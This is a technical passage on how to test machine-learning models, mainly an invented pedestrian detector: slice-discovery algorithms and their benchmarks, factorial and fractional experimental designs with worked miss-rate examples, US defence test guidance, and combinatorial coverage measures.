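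*FreaAI* (2021) uses a significance test instead of a size penalty. It searches slices defined by one to three features, using decision trees, among other shortcuts, to suggest candidates. It calculates how often a random draw of the same size would contain so few correct predictions. For the wet nights, a random draw of ten from the 2,000 cases would include three or more misses about 0.1% of the time. This is well below FreaAI's 5% threshold, but a search through hundreds of slices could produce one such result by chance. Liu and colleagues' AutoSlicer also uses significance tests. It examines the most promising candidates first and skips slices below a minimum size.

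Decision trees are fast, but they divide the data into groups that don't overlap. If a detector is weak both at night and in rain, a tree that splits on night first breaks the rain cases into two groups and may not report rain as a slice. Chung and colleagues planted slices in artificial data and found that searching overlapping combinations of conditions recovered more of them than a tree did.

### Searching when the conditions have no labels

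Algorithms for unlabelled data usually begin with an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes for each input so that similar inputs get similar numbers. Domino uses CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text. CLIP embeds both in the same space, so a photograph of a snowy road gets numbers similar to those for the words "snowy road".

Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a set of overlapping clouds. Each cloud *j* has a typical location in the embedding space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. The likelihood of a case with embedding *z*, true label *y* and prediction *ŷ* is

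Σⱼ P(*j*) × P(*z* | *j*) × P(*y* | *j*)^*γ* × P(*ŷ* | *j*)^*γ*

With *γ* = 0, the model would group images by appearance alone. A larger *γ* makes it favor groups whose members share the same kind of mistake, such as pedestrians the detector missed. Domino keeps the groups in which predictions and true labels disagree most.

To describe a group, Domino averages the group's embeddings, subtracts the average for its most common class, and picks the closest phrase to the result from a prepared list. Subtracting "pedestrian" from a group of pedestrians at night should leave something close to "night". Domino can't describe a group by a condition that isn't on the list. *AttributionScanner* (2024) points out that the descriptions can be misleading when the images differ too much from the image-text model's training images.

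Yu and colleagues replaced the clouds with a network of neighbours. Their algorithm links each case to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space, and the compactness of a slice is the average number of such links per member that stay inside the slice. It then gives each case a weight *wᵢ* between 0 and 1 so as to maximise

Σᵢ *wᵢlᵢ* + *λ* Σᵢⱼ *wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ*

where *lᵢ* is the loss and *qᵢⱼ* is 1 if case *j* is one of the nearest neighbours of case *i*. The first sum favours cases with high loss, the second favours cases that lie close together, and *λ* sets the balance. The weights may add up to no more than a fixed share of the data, and the cases with the highest weights form the slice.

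This method needs only a loss for each case, so it works for object detection, which Domino's design doesn't cover. On street scenes from BDD100K, it found a slice of pedestrians for which the detector's average precision was 53.8%, compared with 71.4% overall. The images that Yu and colleagues sampled from this slice were all night scenes. Li and colleagues had found the same weakness in other detectors using time-of-day labels, so this result helps confirm that the method can find a real condition without such labels. On chest X-rays of healthy patients, it found a slice with 63.3% accuracy, compared with 91.0% overall, and the sampled images all showed the left side view. In both cases, a person had to look at the images to name the condition.

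*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) names high-error slices using the model's own concepts. It applies to concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-readable concepts ("medium size", "lake background") and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE changes one concept at a time to see which concepts most affect the wrong answers, groups the wrong answers by their scores on those concepts, and names each group after the concepts that most determine which answers belong to it.

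This can give a more exact diagnosis than a description of the pictures. Bird classifiers are known to mistake land birds photographed over water for water birds, but Konforti and colleagues' model classified about 80% of land birds over water correctly, so a warning about water backgrounds would have been much too broad. In one group of errors, the model had wrongly labeled the birds as medium-sized, and about 94% of medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. The method requires developers to train a special kind of model and supply a complete set of concepts, and a failure that none of the concepts describes may remain hidden.

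Another option is to create the missing labels and search combinations of them again. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, in which a language model marks the cases that meet a criterion the tester writes in ordinary language. *HiBug2* (2025) enumerates combinations of tags and drops those with too few matching cases. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) fixes the dimensions in advance, such as gender and degree of occlusion, and applies SliceLine to the labels, so every slice it finds is described in terms a safety engineer chose.

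Wrong tags distort a slice's measured error rate. Suppose a detector misses 20% of pedestrians with umbrellas and 2% of everyone else, and only 60% of the pedestrians tagged "umbrella" really have one. The measured miss rate for the tagged slice is then 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 2% = 12.8%. A tester who checks a sample of tags by hand can estimate the 60% and work backwards to 20%. This correction assumes that tagging mistakes are unrelated to the detector's mistakes. If the tagging model and the detector tend to miss the same pedestrians, a risk that Hüger acknowledged for his tags, even the corrected rate can be too low.

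### How well the algorithms recover planted slices

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses, so researchers plant some and test whether an algorithm finds them. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They made a subgroup rare in the training data, tied the right answer to an irrelevant feature, or gave a subgroup wrong labels. For some settings they trained a real model on the altered data, and for others they simulated a model's predictions so that errors outside the planted slice were random.

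Their main measure is precision-at-10, the share of the ten most typical members of a discovered slice that belong to the planted one. Domino identified the planted slice in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, it ranked the planted slice's name (or a synonym) first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of slice. When the model had learned an irrelevant feature, simply sorting the cases by true and predicted label worked better than Domino's mixture model.

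Later papers report higher scores. The table gives precision-at-10 in percent. The first three columns come from Yu and colleagues, who used 886 publicly available settings from the same benchmark, and the last two from Konforti and colleagues, who planted or selected two slices in each dataset. Spotlight and PlaneSpot are earlier clustering methods.

| Method | Irrelevant feature | Rare subgroup | Wrong labels | Faces (CelebA) | Birds (Waterbirds) |
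|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32 | 29 | 43 | 10 | 0 |
| PlaneSpot | 26 | 18 | 29 | – | – |
| Domino | 36 | 53 | 52 | 64 | 62 |
| Manifold compactness | 47 | 61 | 61 | – | – |
| CB-SLICE | – | – | – | 84 | 83 |

The first and fourth columns both use the CelebA photographs of celebrities, but Domino scores 36 in the first and 64 in the fourth, while Spotlight drops from 32 to 10. The scores evidently depend heavily on how the researchers planted the slices and trained the models. Konforti and colleagues suggest that CB-SLICE probably benefits from grouping only the wrong answers, which makes it easier to isolate a planted failure. Its slices therefore contain no correct answers, so a tester who wants the error rate for the condition has to find those separately.

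A high score on planted slices is weak evidence that an algorithm will find real ones, partly because researchers can plant only slices they can label. Yu and colleagues object that this leaves out failures the labels don't capture, which are the reason for using these methods. Planted slices also tend to have the form that the algorithm looks for. In Chung and colleagues' artificial data, every planted slice was defined by one or two attributes, and SliceFinder searches for slices defined that way.

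A trained model may also have weaknesses nobody planted. SliceFinder's accuracy fell when Chung and colleagues planted slices in the census data, which they attribute partly to it finding real weak slices that were counted as mistakes. Simulated models avoid this problem, but their errors are random outside one neat slice, which is rarely true of real models. Using simulated rather than trained models can change a comparison. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that CLIP embeddings beat the best image-only embeddings on photographs by 9 percentage points with simulated models, but they found no difference with trained models.

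The scoring also doesn't penalize false alarms. Each planted slice is scored only against the discovered slice that fits it best, so an algorithm that returned one correct slice and nineteen meaningless ones could still get a perfect score. Every setting contains a planted failure, so the benchmark can't show what an algorithm would return for a model with no particular weakness. A tester with real data has to investigate all twenty slices without knowing which, if any, is genuine.

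### What people conclude from the slices

Even a genuine slice is a collection of images that somebody still has to describe. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), tested whether people describe such collections correctly. They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs, planted no failures, and ran Domino and PlaneSpot on images of aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Each algorithm supplied 20 slices. For comparison, the researchers also assembled 20 groups of randomly chosen errors.

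The participants were 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. Each saw 12 slices, one at a time, without knowing where they came from. A slice appeared as 20 images, with red borders around those in which the model had missed the object. For each slice, participants wrote a description of the kind of image the model seemed to do badly on, marked the images that matched the description, and rated how hard the task was.

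Johnson and colleagues then checked the 180 descriptions against other images. They used CLIP to find images that might match each description, inspected them by hand and kept up to 40 that matched. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical images of the same object. They found enough matching images to judge 136 of the descriptions.

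About half of those (51%) were correct. The share was 73% for Domino's slices, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant, and even that test treated the descriptions as independent although three participants had described each slice. Participants found the task easier with either algorithm than with random errors, and they matched more of the 20 images to their description (about 13, compared with about 9).

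Descriptions that fit the images well were no more likely to be correct. Those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images in an algorithm's slice were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the two algorithms' slices. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of these slices, including one that they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, they gave three different descriptions.

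Johnson and colleagues think the algorithms themselves cause many of the mistakes by selecting images with errors. Suppose a dataset contains 500 pedestrians with backpacks, and the detector misses 10 of them, a rate of 2%. An algorithm that gathers similar-looking errors might present those 10 together with 10 it detected, giving the slice a miss rate of 50%. The description "pedestrians with backpacks" would fit every image in the slice, but it would be wrong to conclude that the detector misses half of all pedestrians with backpacks.

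The percentages depend on how the researchers searched for matching images. CLIP tended to return clear, typical views. The model recognised broccoli in 88% of the images CLIP ranked as most typical, but in only 58% of all the broccoli images. In the appendix to *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, two other ways of searching and comparing give 37% and 68% correct overall, instead of 51%. Domino scored higher than random errors with both methods, at 53% against 20% and 89% against 48%, so its advantage is more certain than any single figure.

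Several participants asked to see more than the 20 images, and one wanted to retrieve others to check a description. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should deliberately show images that contradict a user's guess. A tester can do much the same by writing down the description, collecting new cases that match it whether or not the model failed on them, and counting the errors. The study doesn't show how well specialists would do. A radiologist might describe a group of X-rays better than students described photographs of giraffes, or might see a familiar pattern that isn't there.

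### Conditions that no search can turn into a warning

A search algorithm cannot find a condition that is absent from the data. It may also miss a condition that is present in the images but barely represented in the embedding. For example, captions seldom mention image grain, so an embedding trained on captions may place a grainy frame from an overheating camera next to a clean frame of the same street. A search through that embedding would probably not separate the two.

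For these reasons, finding no high-error slices is poor evidence that a model is safe. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give developers a false sense of security, and advise them to also keep testing on representative, accurately labelled data.

A slice that nobody can name has limited use too. Developers can collect more cases like those in it and retrain the model, or have the system withhold its predictions on similar inputs, but they can't tell a driver when to be careful. The name also has to describe something the user can recognise at the time. A radiographer knows when an X-ray shows the patient from the side, so a warning about side views is usable. Johnson and colleagues give "far away from the camera" as an example of a description too vague to tell which photographs it covers.

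## Factorial experiments that find which conditions raise error

Distance explained much of the gap between the detector's night and day miss rates in the recorded data, and a tester could correct for distance only because someone had labelled it. In an experiment, testers set the conditions themselves. They can place as many distant pedestrians in daylight as in darkness, and wet the road on a night without rain. If they also randomize the order of the trials, unrecorded influences such as a dirty lens spread evenly across the conditions on average, so a difference too large to be due to chance is an effect of the condition.

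In a factorial experiment, testers vary several factors together and measure the error at combinations of their levels. The statistician Ronald Fisher set out the method in *The Design of Experiments* (1935), drawing largely on farm trials. A full factorial design includes every combination, and a fractional design includes a chosen subset. *Common Test Designs*, from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), suggests full designs for roughly three to five factors and fractional designs when there are too many combinations to test.

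### Planning a track test

Suppose the delivery company tests its pedestrian detector on a track to learn how light, rain and distance affect the miss rate. Planners first choose the response, the quantity they will measure. The company records whether the detector misses a dummy pedestrian, because its safety limit applies to misses. Measuring the distance at which the detector first reports the dummy would usually require fewer trials, because it distinguishes a detection at 60 metres from one at 20, whereas a hit-or-miss record treats them alike.

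The tester next chooses the factors and their levels, here day or night, dry or wet, and near or far. Three factors with two levels each give eight combinations, or cells. For a factor that varies continuously, such as distance, two widely spaced levels give the best chance of detecting a straight-line effect, but they can't show a curve. If the detector did worst at middle distances, a test of near and far alone would miss it. To check for a curve, DOT&E recommends adding centre points, which are trials at the middle of each continuous range.

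The planners also have to decide what to do with everything that isn't a factor. They can fix the dummy's clothing, which makes the comparison more precise but limits the result to those clothes, or choose the clothing at random for each trial. The choice matters more in simulation. A trained detector normally gives the same output for the same image, so repeating an identical simulated trial adds no information. The planners have to change something, such as the clothes or the street, to get a new case.

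DOT&E notes that standard designs assume the run order can be randomised. If the team ran every dry trial first, a camera that slowly overheated would make rain appear to raise error. If the team knows of a disturbance in advance, it can use blocking, which means running all the combinations within each group of similar trials. With two test vans, for example, it would run all eight combinations on both and compare them within each van, so that a difference between the vans' cameras would not be mistaken for an effect of light or rain.

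Light is harder to randomise because a team can't switch between day and night from one trial to the next. Teams usually use a split-plot design, running many trials in each day or night session and varying rain (with sprinklers) and distance within it. The sample size for the effect of light is then the number of sessions, not the number of trials. Suppose miss rates vary between otherwise similar sessions with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With four day and four night sessions, the standard error of the light effect can't fall below 3 × √(1/4 + 1/4) = 2.1 points, even with thousands of trials per session. Adding more night sessions would lower this limit.

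### An interaction that one-factor tests miss

These are the invented detector's true miss rates in the eight cells, which differ from those in the earlier examples.

| Condition | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 1% | 3% |
| Day, wet | 2% | 4% |
| Night, dry | 5% | 7% |
| Night, wet | 18% | 24% |

The main effect of a factor is the average error at one level minus the average at the other. For light it is

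(5 + 7 + 18 + 24)/4 − (1 + 3 + 2 + 4)/4 = 13.5 − 2.5 = 11 points

The same calculation gives 12 − 4 = 8 points for rain and 9.5 − 6.5 = 3 points for distance.

Rain's 8-point effect is the average of a 1-point effect by day, when rain raises the average miss rate from 2% to 3%, and a 15-point effect at night, when it raises the rate from 6% to 21%. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. By convention, the size of the interaction is half the difference between the two effects, so the light-by-rain interaction is (15 − 1)/2 = 7 points. The other three interactions (light by distance, rain by distance, and all three together) are 1 point each.

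Many testers would instead change one factor at a time, starting from the easiest cell, where the detector misses 1%. Darkness alone adds 4 percentage points, rain alone adds 1 and distance alone adds 2. Adding these to the initial 1%, testers would predict a miss rate of 8% for distant pedestrians on a wet night, but the detector actually misses 24%. If the company permitted driving wherever the miss rate was under 10%, it would approve this condition based on the one-factor tests.

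The factorial test also uses every trial to estimate every effect. If the team spreads 800 trials evenly over the eight cells, it can compare 400 night trials with 400 day trials, and regroup the same 800 to compare 400 wet trials with 400 dry ones. If it changed one factor at a time instead, it would have 200 trials in each of four cells, and each comparison would use only half of the 800.

Neither the main effects nor the 8% average across the cells reflects the vans' actual use, because both give every cell equal weight regardless of how much the vans operate under its conditions.

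### Analysing the results

The classic analysis is analysis of variance, or ANOVA. It divides the variation in the results into parts that belong to each factor or interaction and a remainder. For each factor it then calculates

*F* = variation between levels / variation within levels

with both quantities adjusted for the number of groups and trials. If a factor has no effect, *F* is about 1 on average. A larger *F* is stronger evidence of some effect, but it does not show that the effect is large, because *F* also grows with the number of trials.

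ANOVA assumes that results vary about equally in every cell, but hit-or-miss results vary much more in a cell with a 24% miss rate than in one with a 1% rate. Logistic regression handles this better, though it can fail when a cell has no misses, which would happen in 37% of tests with 100 trials in the cell with the 1% rate. The estimated log-odds of a miss there are then minus infinity, and the analyst needs a penalised version of the method that keeps estimates finite.

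The choice between points and log-odds also changes what it means to add effects. In the easiest cell, darkness multiplies the odds of a miss by 5.2, rain by 2.0 and distance by 3.1. Multiplying the three, which is the same as adding their log-odds, predicts a 25% miss rate in the worst cell, very close to the true 24%. The close match is luck, because the same method predicts 10% for near pedestrians on a wet night, when the true rate is 18%, and 14% for distant pedestrians on a dry night, when it is 7%. A team with only the four one-factor cells could defend either 8% (adding points) or 25% (adding log-odds) for the worst cell and would have no data to choose between them.

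### How many trials the test needs

Power is the chance that a test will detect an effect of a given size. It depends on the standard error of the estimate. With *n* independent trials per cell and a miss rate of *p* in each, every main effect and interaction above has the standard error

¼ × √(Σ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where the sum runs over the eight cells. With 100 trials per cell, this is 1.8 points. The table gives the approximate power of a test at the 5% significance level, ignoring differences between sessions.

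| Effect | Size | 50 trials per cell | 100 per cell | 300 per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 11 points | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Rain | 8 points | 87% | 99% | over 99% |
| Light by rain | 7 points | 77% | 97% | over 99% |
| Distance | 3 points | 21% | 37% | 81% |

With 800 trials in all, the team will almost certainly find the interaction but will probably miss the effect of distance. Missing it may be acceptable if a 3-point difference is too small to change any decision, but it would still be wrong to report that distance makes no difference.

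DOT&E's *Best Practices for Assessing the Statistical Adequacy of Experimental Designs* (2013), a memorandum from the office's director, describes a common mistake in power calculations. Contractors and government testers were calculating power for a single test of the overall average, such as whether the miss rate across all trials was below a requirement. That power depends on the number of trials but not on their conditions, so it would be the same for 800 trials in dry daylight as for 800 trials spread over the eight cells. The director asked testers to calculate the power to detect each factor's effect instead, because only that can distinguish a good design from a flawed one.

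Some testers objected that the calculation is guesswork because nobody knows before the test how variable the results will be. The director replied that planners can estimate the variation from older systems, simulations and engineering judgement, then revise the estimate after each phase of testing. The delivery company could estimate its variation by running 20 trials per cell first and using those miss rates in the formula.

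A large sample can't make up for a poor arrangement of test conditions. The memorandum's example is a test plan with large targets only at long range and small targets only at short range, so that no analysis could separate the effect of size from that of range. When two factors overlap only partly, their effects can be separated, but the estimates are less precise. Planners measure this loss with the variance inflation factor, which is 1/(1 − *r*²) for two factors with correlation *r*. The standard error is multiplied by its square root. The director's rule of thumb is to keep it below 5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89. At that limit, the standard error is 2.2 times as large as it would be in a balanced test.

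### What a half-size design confuses

Each cell on a test track may need its own set-up, so the team might want to run only four of the eight. A standard half fraction contains these four, where + means night, wet or far. Each sign in the last sign column is the product of the signs for light and rain.

| Cell | Light | Rain | Distance | Light × rain | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night, dry, near | + | − | − | − | 5% |
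| Day, wet, near | − | + | − | − | 2% |
| Day, dry, far | − | − | + | + | 3% |
| Night, wet, far | + | + | + | + | 24% |

Each factor has two trials at each level and no two factors are correlated, but the columns for distance and for light × rain are identical, so the design can't separate their effects. The estimated effect of distance is (3 + 24)/2 − (5 + 2)/2 = 10 points, which is the sum of the true effect of distance (3) and the effect of light × rain (7). Statisticians call this aliasing. An engineer who believed the estimate might buy a camera with a longer range when the detector's real problem is wet roads in the dark.

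More trials in the same four cells would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it. Running the other four cells makes it possible to separate the distance effect from the interaction. Analysed alone, these cells give a distance effect of (7 + 4)/2 − (1 + 18)/2 = −4 points, as if distant pedestrians were easier to see, because the interaction is subtracted in that half (3 − 7). The average of 10 and −4 is the true distance effect, 3 points, and half the difference between them is the interaction, 7 points. A team can therefore start with one half and run the other if the first gives a surprising result.

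Statisticians grade two-level designs by resolution, and the 2013 memorandum defines the three grades that matter most.

| Resolution | What the design confuses |
|---|---|
| III | Main effects with some two-factor interactions |
| IV | Some two-factor interactions with each other, but no main effect with a two-factor interaction |
| V | No main effect or two-factor interaction with another |

The four-cell design has resolution III, which is good for screening a long list of factors when interactions are small. Such designs rely on the sparsity of effects, the observation that a few main effects and low-order interactions dominate most systems. DOT&E relies on it too when it accepts designs that assume interactions among three or more factors are negligible. The track example would satisfy that assumption, since its three-way interaction is only 1 point. The four-cell design needs the much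 stronger assumption that two-factor interactions are also small.

Fractional designs also save less than they seem to when each trial is a hit or a miss, because power depends mainly on the total number of trials. With 800 trials, the standard error is 1.9 points with 200 in each of four cells and 1.8 points with 100 in each of eight. The half fraction saves four set-ups, which is valuable if each involves sprinklers and a night crew. In a simulator, a new combination is usually no harder to produce than another image of an old one, so a tester who needs hundreds of images anyway might as well use all the combinations.

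### Synthetic images as a designed experiment

In *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, Sarkar (2026) applied factorial methods to image models, using programs that generate images with separate controls for properties such as lighting and position. Sarkar proposes a short cycle of generating a small designed set of images, running ANOVA on the model's loss to see which factors matter, creating training images aimed at the weaknesses, and testing again.

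In the main experiment, a small network learned to tell squares, ellipses and hearts apart in black-and-white images. Sarkar put two faults in its 30,000 training images. Squares appeared only on the left, ellipses in the middle and hearts on the right, so the network could guess the shape from its position. The shapes also appeared in only 5 of 40 possible orientations. On balanced images without these restrictions, the network was right 49.9% of the time.

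The audit flagged both planted faults. Orientation had an *F* of 45.9 and horizontal position had an *F* of 2.07, both statistically significant after Holm's correction. But vertical position was also significant, with an *F* of 1.5, even though Sarkar had planted no fault there. Based on these values and the number of images and levels, orientation accounts for about 27% of the variation in the loss, horizontal position for 1.3% and vertical position for 0.9%. The planted position fault therefore had an effect barely larger than that of a factor with no planted fault.

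This is probably because the position fault is an interaction between position and shape. A network that relied only on position would call everything on the left a square. In balanced images, a third of the shapes on the left are squares, so it would be right a third of the time there, and likewise in the middle and on the right. Its error rate would be the same at every position, and whether it got an image wrong would depend entirely on the combination of position and shape. Sarkar's ANOVA examined one factor at a time, so it could barely detect such a fault. He acknowledges that where interactions are strong, testers may need to analyze several factors together and use larger designs.

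Sarkar then added 3,000 training images aimed at the two faults, and accuracy rose from 49.9% to 79.0%. With an extra penalty meant to make the network ignore position, it rose only to 75.1%. Adding the same number of images drawn at random from the balanced set instead raised it to 82.4%, and a related method called domain randomisation raised it to 85.1%. Sarkar treats the last two results as reference points because both methods sample the full balanced range. But anyone with a generator whose controls work independently can sample that range too, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer targeted images for retraining. The two reference methods differ by 2.7 points although both draw on the same balanced images, so the 3.4-point gap between targeted and random images may be partly noise.

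In a second experiment, on outlining objects in computer-drawn scenes, training only on scenes with a plain background left the model dependent on the background (*F* = 89.8). Targeted images raised its score from 0.948 to 0.9995, where 1 is perfect, and random balanced images raised it to 1.000. With the penalty, the *F* for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5. Sarkar interprets this as the model shifting its dependence from one irrelevant factor to another. The rise may instead be due to how little error remained, since the score with the penalty was 0.998. *F* is a ratio, so a tiny difference between camera angles can produce a huge value when the variation within each angle is also tiny.

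The third experiment, which checked the image generator, may be the most useful to testers. Sarkar compared a generator whose controls were independent with one whose style control also changed an object's size. With the second generator, the *F* for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1 and the *F* for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. A simulator whose rain control also darkens the sky would likewise make an effect of darkness look like an effect of rain.

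The promised saving in images is not demonstrated. Sarkar states that eight images are enough for five two-level factors while keeping main effects free of confusion with interactions, and an appendix labels the design resolution IV. But the standard tables in a textbook appendix, *Tables of 2^(k-p) Fractional Factorial Designs*, list the same construction as resolution III, with no effect free of aliasing. In their notation factor 4 equals 12, so the column for the fourth factor is the product of the first two. If those two were light and rain and the fourth were distance, the design would have the same confusion as the four-cell track test. *Available 2-level factorial designs*, a documentation page for the statistics program Minitab, also shows that eight runs can reach resolution IV with four factors but only resolution III with five. Sixteen runs would give resolution V for five factors.

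The mistake didn't affect the reported results because Sarkar never used the eight-image design. He used 5,000 balanced images in the first experiment and 400 in the second, which he says gave more statistical power. With eight images, a two-level factor needs an *F* of about 6 to be significant, even without a correction for multiple tests. A factor that accounts for 1.3% of the variation would rarely reach that, so an eight-image audit would almost certainly have missed the position fault.

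### A full factorial test with 1,458 scenarios

*Robust Analysis for Resilient AI System* (Wang, Jin and Kang, 2025) analysed a much larger designed experiment on a system that predicts whether electronic circuits made by a specialised printer will meet their specification. The experimenters caused faults in up to 20% of the system's sensors, added noise, shifted the inputs away from the training data, changed the proportions of good and bad circuits, and disrupted up to two of its processing pipelines. They also made computers and communication links fail. A full factorial design gave 1,458 hazard scenarios.

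Any computer or link failure stopped the system, so Wang and colleagues removed both factors from the analysis. The five remaining hazards have 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 162 combinations. The original 1,458 scenarios are nine times that number, so the two removed factors probably had three levels each. If so, eight out of nine scenarios included a failure that was enough on its own to stop the system. A short screening test of single hazards could have identified these failures first. DOT&E recommends running such screening experiments early and using their results to design later tests.

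The 14,901 remaining observations should contain a lot of information about which hazards raise error and which combinations are worst. Wang and colleagues used them to compare statistical methods. Their new regression method predicted the system's accuracy and speed better than two existing ones, but they published no estimate of how much each hazard reduced either. The regression also could not estimate all the interactions between pairs of the five hazards, which are the main reason to run a full factorial, because it had only 20 predictors and those interactions would need 32 terms.

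The new method can also hide dangerous conditions. It gives less weight to observations that fit the model badly, so that a few extreme values don't distort the result. If two hazards together raised error far more than their separate effects would suggest, a model without that interaction would fit those observations badly, and the method would give them less weight. The method is useful for describing typical performance, but a safety tester should also look at the observations with the lowest weights.

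### US defence policy

DOT&E issued guidance on designed experiments in 2010. The 2013 memorandum states that the purpose of operational testing, the final tests before forces receive a system, is to describe the system's performance across its whole range of conditions. The director also advised against testing only the most stressful cases. Such tests may find problems, but if every trial is dark, wet and distant, testers can't tell which condition caused them or how the system will perform in milder conditions. The memorandum also cautions that designed experiments give no "magical" way to predict performance outside the conditions tested.

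The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, applies operational testing to systems that use AI. It requires testers to define the operational space and collect evidence across all of it. They must also keep a set of test data that the developers never see, with some examples unlike the training data. The manual mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model, such as a pedestrian detector, learns from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI (such as a chatbot that summarises intelligence reports) and other advanced types of AI until test procedures for them mature.

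The manual gives three examples of up-to-date methods. Combinatorial testing covers many combinations of inputs with few tests, differential testing compares similar systems and investigates where they disagree, and fuzz testing feeds in random or unexpected inputs. All three mainly find faults. In 2013 the director of DOT&E had called combinatorial designs inappropriate in most cases for describing performance across conditions, because they have little power to detect differences between conditions. The two positions are compatible if testers use one set of methods to search for failures and another to measure failure rates. Testers who used only the manual's three examples would find failures but learn little about how often they occur.

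Another Pentagon office published guidance for the earlier, developmental phase, in which tests guide engineers while they can still change the design. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* came out in February 2025, and a companion volume, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, followed in September. Neither is binding. A web page from the same office, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, refers testers to the guidance because formally approved policy was not yet available.

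### Whether learned models are too erratic for this method

The February 2025 guidebook contains the most serious objection to factorial testing of learned models. When testers measure an aircraft's performance at two altitudes, they assume that its performance at altitudes between them falls between the two results. This is usually true of physical systems, and engineers know most of the exceptions, such as the abrupt changes in an aircraft's behaviour near the speed of sound. But a very small change in a learned model's input can sharply change its output, and no theory predicts where this will happen. The Department of Defense concludes that designed experiments tend to make such systems look more predictable than they are and to miss their worst behaviour.

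The objection applies when the company uses the results for values of a continuous factor, such as distance or rainfall, that lie between the tested levels. Results for the tested cells need no interpolation, so the 24% miss rate for distant pedestrians on wet nights would be a direct measurement. Interpolation also isn't needed for factors such as camera type or language, because there are no values between two cameras or two languages.

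Even there, the guidebook concedes that designed experiments might still describe average performance, and there is a good argument for this. A miss rate is an average over many images, and averages can change gradually even when single outputs don't. Suppose a fraction *s* of the images that a camera would record in one condition is shared with those of a second, meaning that the two distributions of images overlap by that much. Then, however erratic the model is,

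|error in first condition − error in second condition| ≤ 1 − *s*

If the distribution of images in slightly heavier rain overlaps 90% with the distribution in lighter rain, the miss rate can change by at most 10 points. A model might fail on one image and succeed on a nearly identical one, but both images can occur in either kind of rain, so such failures largely cancel out when the two miss rates are compared.

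This guarantee is weaker than it looks because the overlap is hard to measure for camera images and may be close to zero. If a fault adds a faint stripe to every image, no image from the faulty camera could have come from a sound one, so the bound allows the miss rate to rise from 0% to 100%. Averages plausibly change smoothly with gradual changes in weather or distance, but testers should check this for each system.

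The team can check interpolation by running trials between the tested levels. In the track test, the detector misses 18% of near pedestrians and 24% of far ones on wet nights, so a straight line predicts a 21% miss rate halfway between. If the team runs 100 trials at that distance and the detector misses 45 pedestrians, the 95% interval is 36% to 55%, and interpolation has clearly failed. If it misses 21, the interval is 14% to 30%. That rules out a large jump at that distance, but there could still be a modest one, or a narrow peak elsewhere in the range.

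Average miss rates that vary smoothly across conditions can still hide a rare failure. Suppose the detector always misses pedestrians in a pose that occurs in one of every 1,000 encounters. This adds only 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate, and a cell with 300 random trials has a 26% chance of including that pose at least once.

The Department of Defense therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Designed experiments may suit the average, while for the worst case the guidebook suggests searches that use the result of each test to choose the next. The department's May 2025 guidance on modelling and simulation still emphasises designed experiments, both on physical systems and on computer models that always give the same output for the same input (Department of Defense, 2025).

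## Coverage of combinations and search for failures in simulation

A track test of three factors with two levels each has eight combinations, but thirteen factors with three levels each have 1,594,323. No team can drive that many, and even a simulator may not be able to run each one often enough to measure an error rate. Testers have to choose which combinations to run, and the right choice depends on whether they want to find failures or measure how often failures happen.

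### Counting the combinations in a test set

Software testers often aim for a set of cases in which every small combination of levels appears at least once. A *t*-way combination fixes the levels of *t* factors, so "night and wet" is a two-way combination and "night, wet and far" is a three-way one. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the *t*-way coverage of a dataset *D* as

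CCᵗ(*D*) = different *t*-way combinations in *D* / all valid *t*-way combinations

where "valid" leaves out impossible combinations, such as direct sunlight at midnight.

Suppose the pedestrian detector's training data contain only three kinds of case: day–dry–near, day–wet–far and night–dry–near. Light, rain and distance form 12 pairs of levels, and these cases contain 8 of them, so two-way coverage is 67%. The missing pairs are night–wet, night–far, dry–far and wet–near. Three-way coverage is 38%, because the data contain 3 of the 8 possible combinations of all three factors.

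Set-difference coverage compares two datasets with each other instead of with every possible combination. It is the share of the combinations in *A* that don't appear in *B*:

SDCCᵗ(*A*, *B*) = *t*-way combinations in *A* but not in *B* / *t*-way combinations in *A*

If the vans meet only day–dry–near and night–wet–near pedestrians, they encounter six pairs. Two of these, night–wet and wet–near, are missing from the training data, so the set difference is 33%. In the other direction, the set difference is 50%, because four of the eight training pairs never occur in use.

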